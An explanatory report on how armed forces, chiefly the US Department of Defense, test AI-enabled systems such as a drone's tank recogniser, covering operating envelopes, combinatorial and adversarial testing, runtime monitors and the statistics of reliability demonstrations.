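# Testing AI systems for military use: where they work, how reliably, and when they may be fielded

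## What is being tested, and by whom?

Armed forces test a new system before they rely on it, in a process called test and evaluation. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. The system enters service only after a fielding decision, in which a responsible authority outside the test team approves it, with or without limits. Military testers developed their methods on aircraft, missiles and vehicles. They now have to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), much of which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. The most complete public rules for testing military AI come from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

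An army might, for example, buy a small drone that carries a camera and a recogniser, a program that finds military vehicles in the video and labels each one as a tank, truck, artillery piece and so on. An operator watches the labelled video and may send a vehicle's position to an artillery unit. If the recogniser misses a tank, friendly troops may encounter it without warning. If it labels a farm tractor as a rocket launcher, artillery may kill the people on the tractor. The army therefore wants to know how often the recogniser is right in different weather and terrain, and for different types of vehicle.

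Recognition is the easiest case to test, because each picture has a right answer. An autonomous vehicle or weapon acts on what its sensors pick up, so an early mistake changes the situation it faces next. A decision-support model drafts, ranks or summarises for a person. If it ranks possible targets for a staff officer, for example, its value depends partly on what the officer does with the list. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often keeping a memory. An agent planning a supply convoy might search databases, reserve trucks and send messages, and testers would have to accept several different plans as good.

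### Trials, scores and the test article

A trial is one attempt by the system at one task under recorded conditions. For the recogniser, it might be one pass over one parked tank, with the altitude, camera angle, light, weather and any camouflage netting recorded. Without these details the result is of little use, because successes on clear summer mornings are poor evidence of how the recogniser will perform in fog.

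Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as correct. Suppose the vehicle is a T-72 tank and the recogniser labels it "armoured vehicle". The trial is a success if the scoring rule requires only the broad class, but a failure if it requires the model of tank. The correctness rate is the share of trials that the scoring rule counts as correct, so a rate reported without its rule is close to meaningless.

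The main American rulebook for operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), defines a near equivalent, accuracy, as the percentage of a model's predictions or classifications that are correct over a specific dataset. The manual also requires test strategies to include measures such as precision and recall, and an invented example shows why. The drone flies over 200 sites, 50 of which hold a tank. The recogniser reports a tank at 40 sites and is right about 36 of them. It misses 14 tanks and raises 4 false alarms, so it is correct at 182 of the 200 sites, an accuracy of 91%. A recogniser that never reported a tank would still have an accuracy of 75%, because 150 of the sites have no tank. Precision, the share of reported tanks that are real, is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall, the share of real tanks that the recogniser reports, is 36 out of 50, or 72%.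 A commander whose column has to drive past those sites will care most about recall.

All these figures describe a test article, the exact version and configuration that the testers used. For the recogniser, the test article consists of the trained model, the software around it, the camera and the computer on the drone. Engineers often compress a model to run on a small computer, and the Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider how this affects performance. If the 91% came from the full model on a laboratory server, the compressed copy on the drone is a different test article and needs its own trials.

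The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, defines two further terms, reliability and robustness. Reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended ones. A tank recogniser that meets its requirement on every summer's day but fails in snow is reliable under summer conditions but not robust. If the requirement is to find 90% of tanks, a recogniser that finds 60% in any weather is unreliable, though it is robust in a limited sense.

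The memorandum directs the agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to have both properties, but neither definition contains a number. The words "as required" leave each programme to write its own requirement. No recogniser ever built works "without failure" in the literal sense, so the requirement has to state how much error is tolerable and under which conditions. Without that statement, trials cannot show that a recogniser is reliable.

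### From the developer to service

An evaluation compares test results with the requirement. If the army asked for 90% recall in daylight, the 200 results above are test data, and the finding that 72% falls short is an evaluation. The authority must still decide whether to field the system. It might send the drone to a unit that has nothing better, on condition that nobody treats a lack of detections as proof that the road is empty. It might also refuse a recogniser that met its requirement if the enemy has changed its vehicles since the trials.

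Several organisations produce the evidence, roughly in sequence. First, the company developing the recogniser runs it on its own images throughout training to find faults and choose between versions. Defence documents call this contractor testing.

Developmental testing follows or overlaps with it, and is meant to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Government test teams usually plan and run it to support the programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase. They might test the system first on stored images, then on a bench with the drone's own computer, and then in flight over a range with vehicles parked at known positions. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programmes and gives independent advice on the others that the office oversees.

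Operational testing instead examines whether ordinary users can carry out their mission with the system. An operational test agency, independent of the developer, runs the test. The Department of Defense's general rules for this stage, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), require trained operators to use a system representative of the one that will enter production or service, in realistic conditions that include extreme weather and the expected threats. In a test of the recogniser, soldiers would operate it instead of the company's engineers, and they would face vehicles under nets, decoys, dust, and an opposing force that jams the radio link. The agency judges whether the system is effective, meaning the unit can do its job with it, and suitable, meaning the unit can operate and maintain it in the field. Separate live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.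 For AI, the Department of Defense manual extends these tests to attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the test agencies and is the principal adviser to the Secretary of Defense on operational testing. The director keeps a list of programmes under oversight and reports on them independently. A different official, usually a milestone decision authority in the acquisition system, considers the test reports and decides whether to field a system. Certain autonomous weapons need a further senior approval.

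The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an older, tidier version of this sequence in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The Air Force finished developmental testing before it began operational testing. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. After an aircraft passed both, the Air Force cleared it for use, and declared an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit could use it effectively. Full operating capability often came years later and marked the end of development and testing.

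The 2024 instruction makes the sequence of tests less strict. It encourages integrated events, in which one flight supplies data to the contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers, because faults are cheaper to fix when found early. Sharing data adds work for the operational testers, who must have a formal process for deciding which shared data are good enough for their purposes and must recheck data they have already accepted if a later change to hardware or software may have affected them.

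### Why learned systems are harder to test

Some military AI consists of rules that people wrote by hand. For example, a program might warn a drone's operator when the battery falls below 20%. A tester can read that rule, try 19%, 20% and 21%, and be fairly sure of what will happen at 50% without trying it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats such AI as "just software" and leaves it to standard software testing.

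The recogniser has no such rule for the tester to read. Its developers used supervised learning. They gathered many images and labelled each one correctly, and a training process adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers matched the labels. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters. No single parameter represents a turret or a gun barrel, so the tester cannot look up the boundary between "tank" and "truck" and place trials on either side of it.

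Because the model's logic comes from its training data, it also picks up accidental patterns in that data. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the model may have learned partly to recognise sand. It would then score well on test images from the same desert and badly on images from a forest, and the design documents would not reveal the problem. The Department of Defense guidebook lists related problems: outputs that are hard to predict, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and models too complex and opaque to inspect. Together, these make success in trials weaker evidence that the system will work in similar cases, because nobody can be sure which cases the model treats as similar. Large hand-coded programs can't be tested exhaustively either, so the difference is partly one of degree. With a learned model, testers mainly lose the ability to reason from the design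 about cases they did not try.

The National Academies committee was certain that models in service will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. It gave the example of a model mislabeling an object because nothing like it was in its training data. Such an error becomes serious when the label informs a decision about a target.

Learned systems also change often, and it is hard to limit what each change affects. A programmer can raise the battery warning from 20% to 25% without altering anything else, but adding a new enemy vehicle to the recogniser normally means retraining the model on new images, which can also change how it handles the old vehicles. The Department of Defense manual warns test planners that even two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

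A test sequence that ends with a finished product suits AI poorly, because AI needs repeated rounds of training, evaluation and retraining as conditions change. The National Academies committee concluded for this reason that the Air Force's test processes, which had worked well for most weapons for some 70 years, fail for AI. The department has since accepted the criticism on paper: its 2024 manual requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after the system enters service.

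### What the American rules cover

According to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. Manual 5000.101 therefore binds the department's own organisations, and the AI guidebook of February 2025 advises them. In September the department published a second guidebook, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for machines that act physically without continuous human control. It warns that when no operator is at the controls, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

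Directive 3000.09, of January 2023, is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quoting the Congressional Research Service. The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still carried the 2023 version unchanged.

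Manual 5000.101 covers less than its title suggests. It focuses on supervised learning, for which the department considers test procedures most mature, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices from how well the sequence turns out, which suits machines that must manoeuvre. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code, and includes the large language models behind chatbots and most current agents. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types matured. It had not done so by 11 July 2026, when the Department of Defense's list of manuals, *DoD Issuances*, still showed the original date of 9 December 2024 and no revision.

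The manual covers the recogniser. None of the three documents covers a language model that drafts plans for a staff officer. The manual excludes generative AI, the February guidebook leaves it to future editions, and the September guidebook omits decision aids that do not physically act. The general duty to test under Instruction 5000.98 still applies if the department buys such a model through the acquisition system, but testers have no procedures written for this kind of model.

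In the meantime, the department is buying tools for that job. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, invited proposals for a common test harness that could assess any contractor's model as soon as the model was released. The unit wanted to audit agents safely, attack models automatically with hostile prompts, simulate failing networks, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Three months later, the White House memorandum gave the Secretary of War and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, to be published only "where appropriate".

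## How do testers find out where a system works and where it does not?

Testers cannot try a system in every condition it may meet, so they run a limited number of trials across the conditions that seem to matter and use the results to work out where the system performs acceptably. The conditions in which the evidence shows acceptable performance are called the operating envelope. For the tank recogniser, the envelope might include daylight, light rain and open ground, but not fog.

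### From the mission to a list of conditions

Testers start by describing the mission in enough detail to test. "Detect tanks" is too vague. A usable description would be that an artillery unit will fly a drone 200 to 500 metres above a river valley, by day and night, from March to November, to find armoured vehicles that the enemy is trying to hide. From this, testers can tell that they must include darkness and camouflage but can leave out arctic snow. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends breaking down the mission in this way because the official requirements for such systems are often too broad, incomplete or untestable.

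Next, testers list the conditions that may change the result, which are called factors. For weather alone, the guidebook lists temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, light, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy's actions add many more. Distance and timing are also factors for an autonomous vehicle, because it reacts to how far away other things are and when they move. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. For a language model that summarises intelligence reports, the factors might be the length of the reports, their language and whether they contradict each other. Agents are even harder to test, because nobody can list all their possible actions in advance.

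Studying how the system could cause harm can reveal conditions that a list of weather and terrain would miss. The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which experts did such a study before the test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the compulsory safety reviews, the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, some of them in the handover of control between the human and the machine. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

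Many factors on a long list will not affect a system's performance, and an experiment can show which ones do. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes one such experiment by a Pentagon-funded university team. The team took a public collection of overhead images of aircraft and recorded five factors for each image: resolution, type of landscape, hour of the day, camera angle and season. It then trained 31 small detection models, withholding one level of one factor from each, such as all the images of one landscape. If a model does worse after its developers leave out a landscape, landscape is a dimension of its envelope. Resolution, landscape and hour significantly affected precision, recall and a score that combines the two, while season significantly affected only recall. A random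 label that the team added as a control had no significant effect, as expected. The method becomes impractical for studying combinations of factors, because each combination needs its own model.

Testers then divide each factor into levels, such as day, dusk and night for light. Combinatorial methods need this because they work only with a finite set of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. Grouping values into levels always loses some information. If "fog" covers every visibility below 1,000 metres, a success at 900 metres counts as a success in fog, though it is little evidence that the system works at 100 metres.

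### Allocating the trials

Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations (3^10). At ten minutes per pass, testing each combination once would take more than 400 days of continuous flying. Repeating one convenient condition many times shows only how much the results vary in that condition.

Testers who start from good conditions and change one factor at a time need fewer tests, but they miss interactions, where the combined effect of two factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the recogniser finds 95% of bare tanks in clear weather, 85% of tanks under nets in clear weather, and 80% of bare tanks in fog. Subtracting both losses from 95% gives an estimate of about 70% for netted tanks in fog. The real figure might be 30%, because fog removes the outline and the net removes the texture, and the model needs one or the other.

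A designed experiment changes several factors together in a planned pattern. Testers would fly all four combinations of fog and netting, repeat each one, and randomize the order where they can, so that they don't mistake the effect of a gradually dirtier lens for an effect of the weather. They then fit a statistical model that estimates the effects of the factors, both individually and in combination. Department of Defense rules require scientific methods of this kind. In practice, weather limits these experiments because testers can hang a net at any time but have to wait for fog.

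Unlike designed experiments, combinatorial testing looks for combinations of factor levels that cause failure, and it includes every small combination in at least one trial. According to tutorial slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), designed experiments suit a small number of factors that raise or lower a result, while combinatorial testing suits software with many inputs and a pass-or-fail result.

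Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, but these nine trials include every pair of levels:

| Trial | Light | Weather | Terrain | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | desert | none |
| 2 | day | rain | grassland | net |
| 3 | day | fog | forest | paint |
| 4 | dusk | clear | grassland | paint |
| 5 | dusk | rain | forest | none |
| 6 | dusk | fog | desert | net |
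| 7 | night | clear | forest | net |
| 8 | night | rain | desert | paint |
| 9 | night | fog | grassland | none |

Trial 6 combines fog with a net, trial 7 combines night with forest, and each of the 54 pairs appears in at least one trial. The more factors there are, the more trials this method saves. Ten factors with three levels each have 59,049 possible combinations. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with nine pairs of levels, which makes 405 pairs of levels to cover. A single trial covers 45 of them. Tables by Colbourn and colleagues (2010) show that the smallest set that covers all 405 has 13 or 14 trials.

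The ten factors also have 3,240 combinations of three levels, and those fifteen trials can cover at most 1,800 of them. In the small table, no trial combines night, fog and forest, so a recogniser that fails only in that combination would pass all nine trials. Testers also can't tell from one failure what caused it. If the recogniser misses the tank in trial 6, the reason could be the fog, the net, the dusk, the desert or some combination, and testers have to fly more trials to separate them. Above all, a single success is weak evidence of a high correctness rate. A recogniser that misses half of all netted tanks in fog still has an even chance of passing its only trial with that pair.

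Covering larger combinations requires more trials. For ten factors with three levels each, Colbourn and colleagues put the smallest set that covers every combination of levels for any three factors at between 39 and 45 trials. Covering any four factors takes between 117 and 159, and any six takes between 972 and 1,449. Some evidence suggests that testers can stop at six. In studies from 1999 to 2004, which NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises, one or two factors triggered most software failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. In several later studies, tests that covered every four-way to six-way combination found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, though NIST does not guarantee this in general.

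Applying that result to the recogniser would be risky. A fault in conventional software usually needs only a few conditions, such as a height of zero together with a low volume, but a learned model may fail on a particular pattern of shadow that nobody listed as a factor. Combinatorial testing can avoid obvious gaps in the combinations of listed factors with relatively few tests, but it does not show how unlisted factors affect the model.

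The same counting works on past trials. Kuhn and colleagues describe how to measure what share of combinations an existing test set covers, even if nobody designed it for coverage. An army that receives the results of 300 test flights from a developer could use this method to find the missing pairs and fly only those.

### Scoring, and what an average hides

Testers score each trial by the rule they fixed beforehand. A simple rule treats all errors alike, although calling a tank an armoured vehicle is less serious than calling it a bus. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center developed scoring methods that give partial credit according to how close the answer is in a tree of categories. In its trials on invented results, some weights for setting that credit favoured a model that stopped at "armoured vehicle", and others favoured one that went on to name a type. The choice of weights is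 therefore a military judgement about which errors are worse, and testers should make it before they know which model benefits.

Testers can see where a system works and where it does not by sorting its scores by condition. Suppose the recogniser is right in 890 of 900 trials in clear weather and in 60 of 100 trials in fog. Overall, it is right in 950 of 1,000 trials, or 95%. Testers who looked only at that average would miss that the rate is almost 99% in clear weather and 60% in fog.

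The 95% also depends on how much of the test took place in fog. If the unit's valley is foggy 40% of the time, the same two rates give an average of about 83%. Even that average is of little use to a commander on a foggy morning, when the rate is 60%. A designed experiment would have run more of its trials in fog, since the clear-weather rate was already well established.

Testers can sort results into groups that are too small to be useful. The 100 trials in fog might include only eight with a net at night, which is too few to estimate a rate well. Each group needs enough trials for a useful confidence bound, a calculated limit on the true correctness rate. If testers divide the results into dozens of small groups, a few will also look bad by chance. Testers can use a statistical model to share information between groups, but they then have to assume that the factors combine in some regular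 way. They do better to fly more trials in conditions where a weak spot would be dangerous.

### Searching near the boundary

The first, coarse map may show that the recogniser meets a 90% requirement at a visibility of 1,000 metres and fails it at 500. Testers would next try 750 metres, then a higher or lower visibility depending on the result. This concentrates trials where performance changes quickly, rather than on clear days when the recogniser nearly always succeeds.

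The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends such adaptive designs for electronic warfare systems that use AI. Testers of these systems typically have a few weeks at a test facility, which is enough time for only a couple of thousand runs. They begin with a sparse set of trials, then add new ones where the results vary most or the system makes the most errors. The method needs a rule for when to stop, and it works best when the boundary is smooth. It can miss a small pocket of failure far from the boundary, so testers should still run some trials in conditions that look safe.

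Live trials are expensive, so much of the searching happens in simulation. The testers could run the recogniser overnight on computer-generated video and lower the visibility ten metres at a time. Simulation also lets them try things that would be dangerous on a range, such as an autonomous vehicle losing its brakes near soldiers. The Department of Defense manual calls for combining live equipment with simulated elements, for example by having a real operator control a simulated drone.

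A simulation is evidence only if it behaves like the real system in the real world. Testers check this, a step called validation, by comparing simulated and live trials in the same conditions. Suppose the recogniser finds 94% of real tanks and 95% of simulated tanks in clear weather, but 62% of real tanks and 85% of simulated ones in fog. The simulation is adequate for clear weather, but its fog is too easy for the recogniser, so testers who used it to find the boundary between where the system works and where it does not would put that boundary in the wrong place. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average, to run the system's actual software, and to use government-owned simulators, which keeps the test separate from the developer's goals.

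The simulation also has to represent the hardware. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center built a virtual lens, camera and image classifier, then damaged pixels, dimmed the picture, and doubled and halved the resolution. These changes altered the classifier's performance, so a simulation that assumes a perfect camera would mispredict the performance of a drone with a worn one. The team had not yet calibrated its virtual camera against a real detection system.

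Testers most want simulation for conditions they cannot reproduce in live trials, so they have no live results from those conditions to validate the simulator against. They can argue that a simulator that was right at 600 metres is probably right at 500, but the argument weakens as conditions get further from those tested live. This is a good reason to follow the guidebook in using simulation to complement live trials, never to replace them.

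### Inputs that nobody planned

Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, whereas the trials described so far use conditions that testers anticipated. For the drone, these inputs might be half-transmitted video frames, a frozen picture, or a position report that puts the drone underground. Testers check whether the software crashes, reports an error, or keeps labelling tanks in the frozen picture as if it were live.

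Testing with random inputs is a good way to find missing error checks but a poor way to find recognition errors. Most random pictures don't resemble anything real, so a failure on one may have no military importance. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center reviewed published practice and concluded that producing valid and meaningful inputs remains difficult. Scoring the system's answers is also a problem, because a randomly altered picture may have no agreed label.

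Two related methods need no labels. In differential testing, testers give the same input to two similar systems, such as the full recogniser and the compressed copy on the drone, and investigate when the answers differ. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as mirroring a picture of a tank, and check whether the answer stays the same. Testers can use both methods on huge numbers of pictures, but neither method can detect an error that stays the same throughout, such as when both models call a certain tractor a rocket launcher.

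### Comparing the test data with the place of use

The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to define what makes their data adequate, and it suggests two comparisons. One measures how much the test data differ from the training data, since a model may do well on near-copies of pictures it has already seen. The other measures how closely the test data match the environment where the unit will operate. Testers need both because test data can differ greatly from the training data and still not resemble that environment.

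One way to measure the match is to compare sets of combinations. Let *O* be the pairs of levels that occur in records from the area of operations, and *T* the pairs that occur in the test data. The gap is the share of *O* that is missing from *T*:

gap = (number of pairs in *O* but not in *T*) ÷ (number of pairs in *O*)

If the records contain 300 pairs and the test data lack 45 of them, the gap is 15%. The calculation also identifies the 45 missing pairs, so the testers know what to fly next. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center has built such measures into a software tool called CODEX, which grew out of work for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video with AI.

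Such gaps seem to be connected with errors, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) uses differences between datasets to anticipate where a classifier will go wrong. It also notes that other researchers have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage in deep learning. A gap of zero does not prove that the test data are representative, because the calculation includes only recorded factors and counts a pair that appears once the same as a pair that appears a thousand times. CODEX can now also report frequencies, which addresses the second weakness but not the omission of unrecorded factors.

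Testers have no field records from a future war, so they have to build *O* from intelligence, exercises and defence planning scenarios. The comparison can be no better than that estimate of *O*. The Department of Defense manual requires the independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developer, to include examples unlike the training data. This requirement is meant to allow for surprises.

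### Declaring the envelope and noticing its edge

The testers can now write down the envelope. The recogniser's might be daylight, with visibility of at least 1,000 metres, from 200 to 500 metres above the ground, over desert or grassland, against tanks without nets. The envelope excludes conditions in which the system failed and conditions that nobody tested. The declaration should list these separately, because a commander may reasonably risk using the system in an untested condition but not in one where it is known to fail.

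Any statement of where a system works covers conditions that were not tested. Testers may have flown at 200, 350 and 500 metres and infer that 420 metres is also safe. For a missile, the laws of flight support that inference. According to guidance from the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, machine learning has no comparable underlying theory, which makes it hard to infer performance between test points. Testers can check the inference by flying extra trials at random points inside the proposed envelope. If several fail, the envelope is too large or includes scattered conditions in which the system does not work.

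Once the drone is in service, someone or something has to notice when it leaves the envelope. Some limits are easy to monitor. The drone can measure its height, and a clock and a weather sensor can detect dusk and fog. Detecting that a picture is unlike those the model was trained on, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection, is harder. A common method compares the model's internal representation of a new picture with those of its training pictures, and gives a warning if even the nearest ones are far away.

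*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two situations that a monitor has to detect. A car designed for Europe may meet a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the conditions its designers intended. It may also meet something its designers intended it to handle but that was missing from the training data. A check on location or weather would not detect the second situation, because the car is operating where it should be. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to civil aircraft that use a camera to help them land.

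A monitor also makes errors, so testers have to test it too. Suppose it gives a warning for 95% of foggy pictures and 5% of clear ones, and one picture in ten is foggy. Out of 1,000 pictures, it flags 95 foggy ones and 45 clear ones, so about a third of its warnings are false, and operators may start to ignore them. It can also miss the recogniser's mistakes on pictures that resemble the training data. A good inflatable decoy looks like the tanks in that data, so the recogniser will label it as a tank and the monitor will give no warning.

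The system also needs a safe response to a warning. The recogniser could remove its labels and tell the operator to rely on the plain video. An autonomous vehicle might stop or return to base. The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a simpler and fully predictable program monitors the autonomous one and takes control if the autonomous program approaches a safety limit. Testers can also push a vehicle closer to its boundary when a reliable program is ready to take over.

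### When the enemy chooses the conditions

All these methods take the conditions as given. In war, an enemy chooses some of them, and will choose those in which the system fails. Suppose the recogniser finds 95% of bare tanks and 40% of tanks under a certain net. If one tank in ten on the test range had the net, the recogniser would find 89.5% of the tanks there. An enemy who learns of the weakness will put the net on every tank, and the rate will fall to 40%. On this view, results from a test range are a poor guide to how the system will perform in combat.

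The objection applies more strongly to the average than to the map, because the map already included the 40% result. Testers can separate the factors the enemy controls from those it does not, and report the worst result for the factors it controls instead of the average. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the enemy has to discover the weakness first, nets take time to use and slow vehicles down, and the enemy cannot control fog. A commander who has the worst known result can still decide whether the drone is worth using.

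A trick that testers have not tried could produce a worse result than any seen so far, so they also need people who look for new ones. In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. Under the Department of Defense manual, live-fire tests must include deceptive inputs, corrupted data, interrogation (questioning the model to learn about it) and extraction of information. For the recogniser, the team might paint patterns on a tank, build decoys, or park tanks among buses, and change its approach whenever something works.

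This team can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system has none, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the system. The central problem, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, is that the team works from assumptions about how the enemy behaves, and the real enemy may behave differently. An opponent with a captured drone could test camouflage against it for months, while the army's team may have had two weeks.

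Some weaknesses will first appear in service. The guidebook recommends that monitoring and attacks by friendly teams continue after fielding. This requires staff and equipment on an ongoing basis and causes some disruption to the units that use the system. If the drone suddenly finds fewer tanks than other sources report, the enemy may have found a new net that hides them. The army can then test that net, shrink the drone's operating envelope, and warn its units while the developer works on a better model. Until the warning arrives, those units will be relying on outdated information about where the drone works.

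## What does a correctness rate from repeated trials prove?

Suppose the tank recogniser makes 100 passes over tanks, all within its operating envelope, and finds the tank on 90 of them. Its observed correctness rate is 90%, but another 100 passes might produce 86 successes, or 93. The army wants to know the true rate, the share it would get right over an unlimited number of passes in the same conditions. A test can only rule out true rates that would have made the observed result very unlikely. More trials can rule out more of these rates, but no finite number of trials can measure the true rate exactly.

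### The binomial model

The standard calculation assumes that the recogniser has the same probability *p* of success on every trial and that no trial affects another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is then

P(*k*) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The last two terms give the probability of one particular order of successes and failures, and the bracket is the number of possible orders. For a recogniser with a true rate of 90%, the chance of exactly two successes in three trials is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%.

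Testers use the formula in reverse to find which values of *p* are compatible with 90 successes in 100. If the true rate were 82.4%, the recogniser would score 90 or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 95.1%, it would score 90 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The range between these values, about 82% to 95%, is the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval. An army that asked for at least 90% therefore has no proof that the recogniser meets its requirement, since one with a true rate of 84% could have produced the same score. If the army cares only about the minimum, testers can put the whole 5% risk at the lower end, which gives a lower confidence bound of about 84%.

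The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials grows. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials it runs from 88% to 92%, so ten times as many trials make it only about three times narrower. Small groups of trials prove very little. If the recogniser finds six of eight netted tanks at night, the interval runs from 35% to 97%. Even so, a modest test can settle whether a system meets a requirement if the result is far enough from it. When the recogniser found 36 of 50 tanks in the earlier example, the interval for recall ran from 58% to 84%. All of that range is below the 90% requirement, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

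The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's study of autonomous cars for the RAND Corporation, explains this interpretation. The figure is not the probability that this particular recogniser is good enough, which would take more information to calculate.

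### When the model misleads

The calculation can be badly wrong if trials are not independent. Suppose the 100 passes were ten passes over each of ten parked tanks, and the recogniser gave the same answer every time it saw a given tank. The test then contains only ten independent results. If the recogniser was right about nine of the ten tanks, the interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%, far wider than for 90 out of 100 independent passes. Counting every frame of a video as a trial is worse, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Some systems also give different results when they repeat the same task. Repeated runs can measure that variation, but they do not test the system on new tasks.

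The system also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If the developer installs a new model after pass 60, the remaining 40 passes test a different system, and the combined rate describes neither version. The Department of Defense guidebook for AI lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

Finally, the trials have to resemble the conditions of use. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, by Milletarì and Kundu (2026) of Microsoft, applies the binomial model to AI agents and points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A million passes over bare tanks in sunshine would give an extremely narrow interval around a rate that has little to do with netted tanks in fog. The interval measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of trials, not how closely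 those trials resemble the conditions of use.

### Tests that allow no failures

Many requirements set a minimum, such as 95% reliability, and the simplest way to demonstrate it is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the system only if every one succeeds. Call the required success rate *R*. A system with exactly that rate succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *R*^*n*. To keep this probability at 5% or less, testers need

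*R*^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*R*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounding up, testers need 29 trials without failure to demonstrate 90% reliability, 59 for 95%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. For high requirements, the number is close to three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so each tenfold improvement in the requirement takes about ten times as many trials.

If a system succeeds in all 59 trials of the test, the army can claim with 95% confidence that the system's reliability is at least 95%. A system that fails an average of once in 100 trials will pass this test more often than not, so a score of 59 out of 59 does not show that a system never fails, though it can look that way in a briefing.

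However, a system that is truly 99% reliable has only a 0.99^59, or about 55%, chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. The army would therefore reject it 45% of the time, even though it fails only a fifth as often as the requirement allows. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence manual, calls the risk of rejecting good equipment the producer's risk and the risk of accepting bad equipment the consumer's risk. Only an infinitely long test would remove both risks.

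A longer test that tolerates a few failures can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's. Each plan in this table gives a 95% reliable system a chance of about 5% of passing:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% reliable system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

An army that has only 59 missiles to fire may have to accept the first plan, but there is no good reason to accept it for a recogniser running on stored video, where extra trials cost little. Under the first plan, a developer also needs a system that is about 99.9% reliable to have a 94% chance of passing, so a short test can make the product more expensive.

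The US Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires a test strategy to state the sample size and, where appropriate, the test's confidence and power. In a test to demonstrate reliability, power is the chance that a system as good as the developer expects will pass. A plan that states the confidence but not the power leaves out the risk of rejecting a good system. How high to set the required rate is a separate decision that depends on the mission and the harm an error would cause.

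### Trying again after a failure

A 90% reliable system has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-trial plan. If it fails, the developer might blame a loose cable and ask for another attempt. If the army allows five independent attempts in total and accepts any pass, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^5, or about 21%. With 20 attempts, it is about 62%. The developer could then truthfully state in the final report that the system completed 29 trials without failure, even though the system had not improved.

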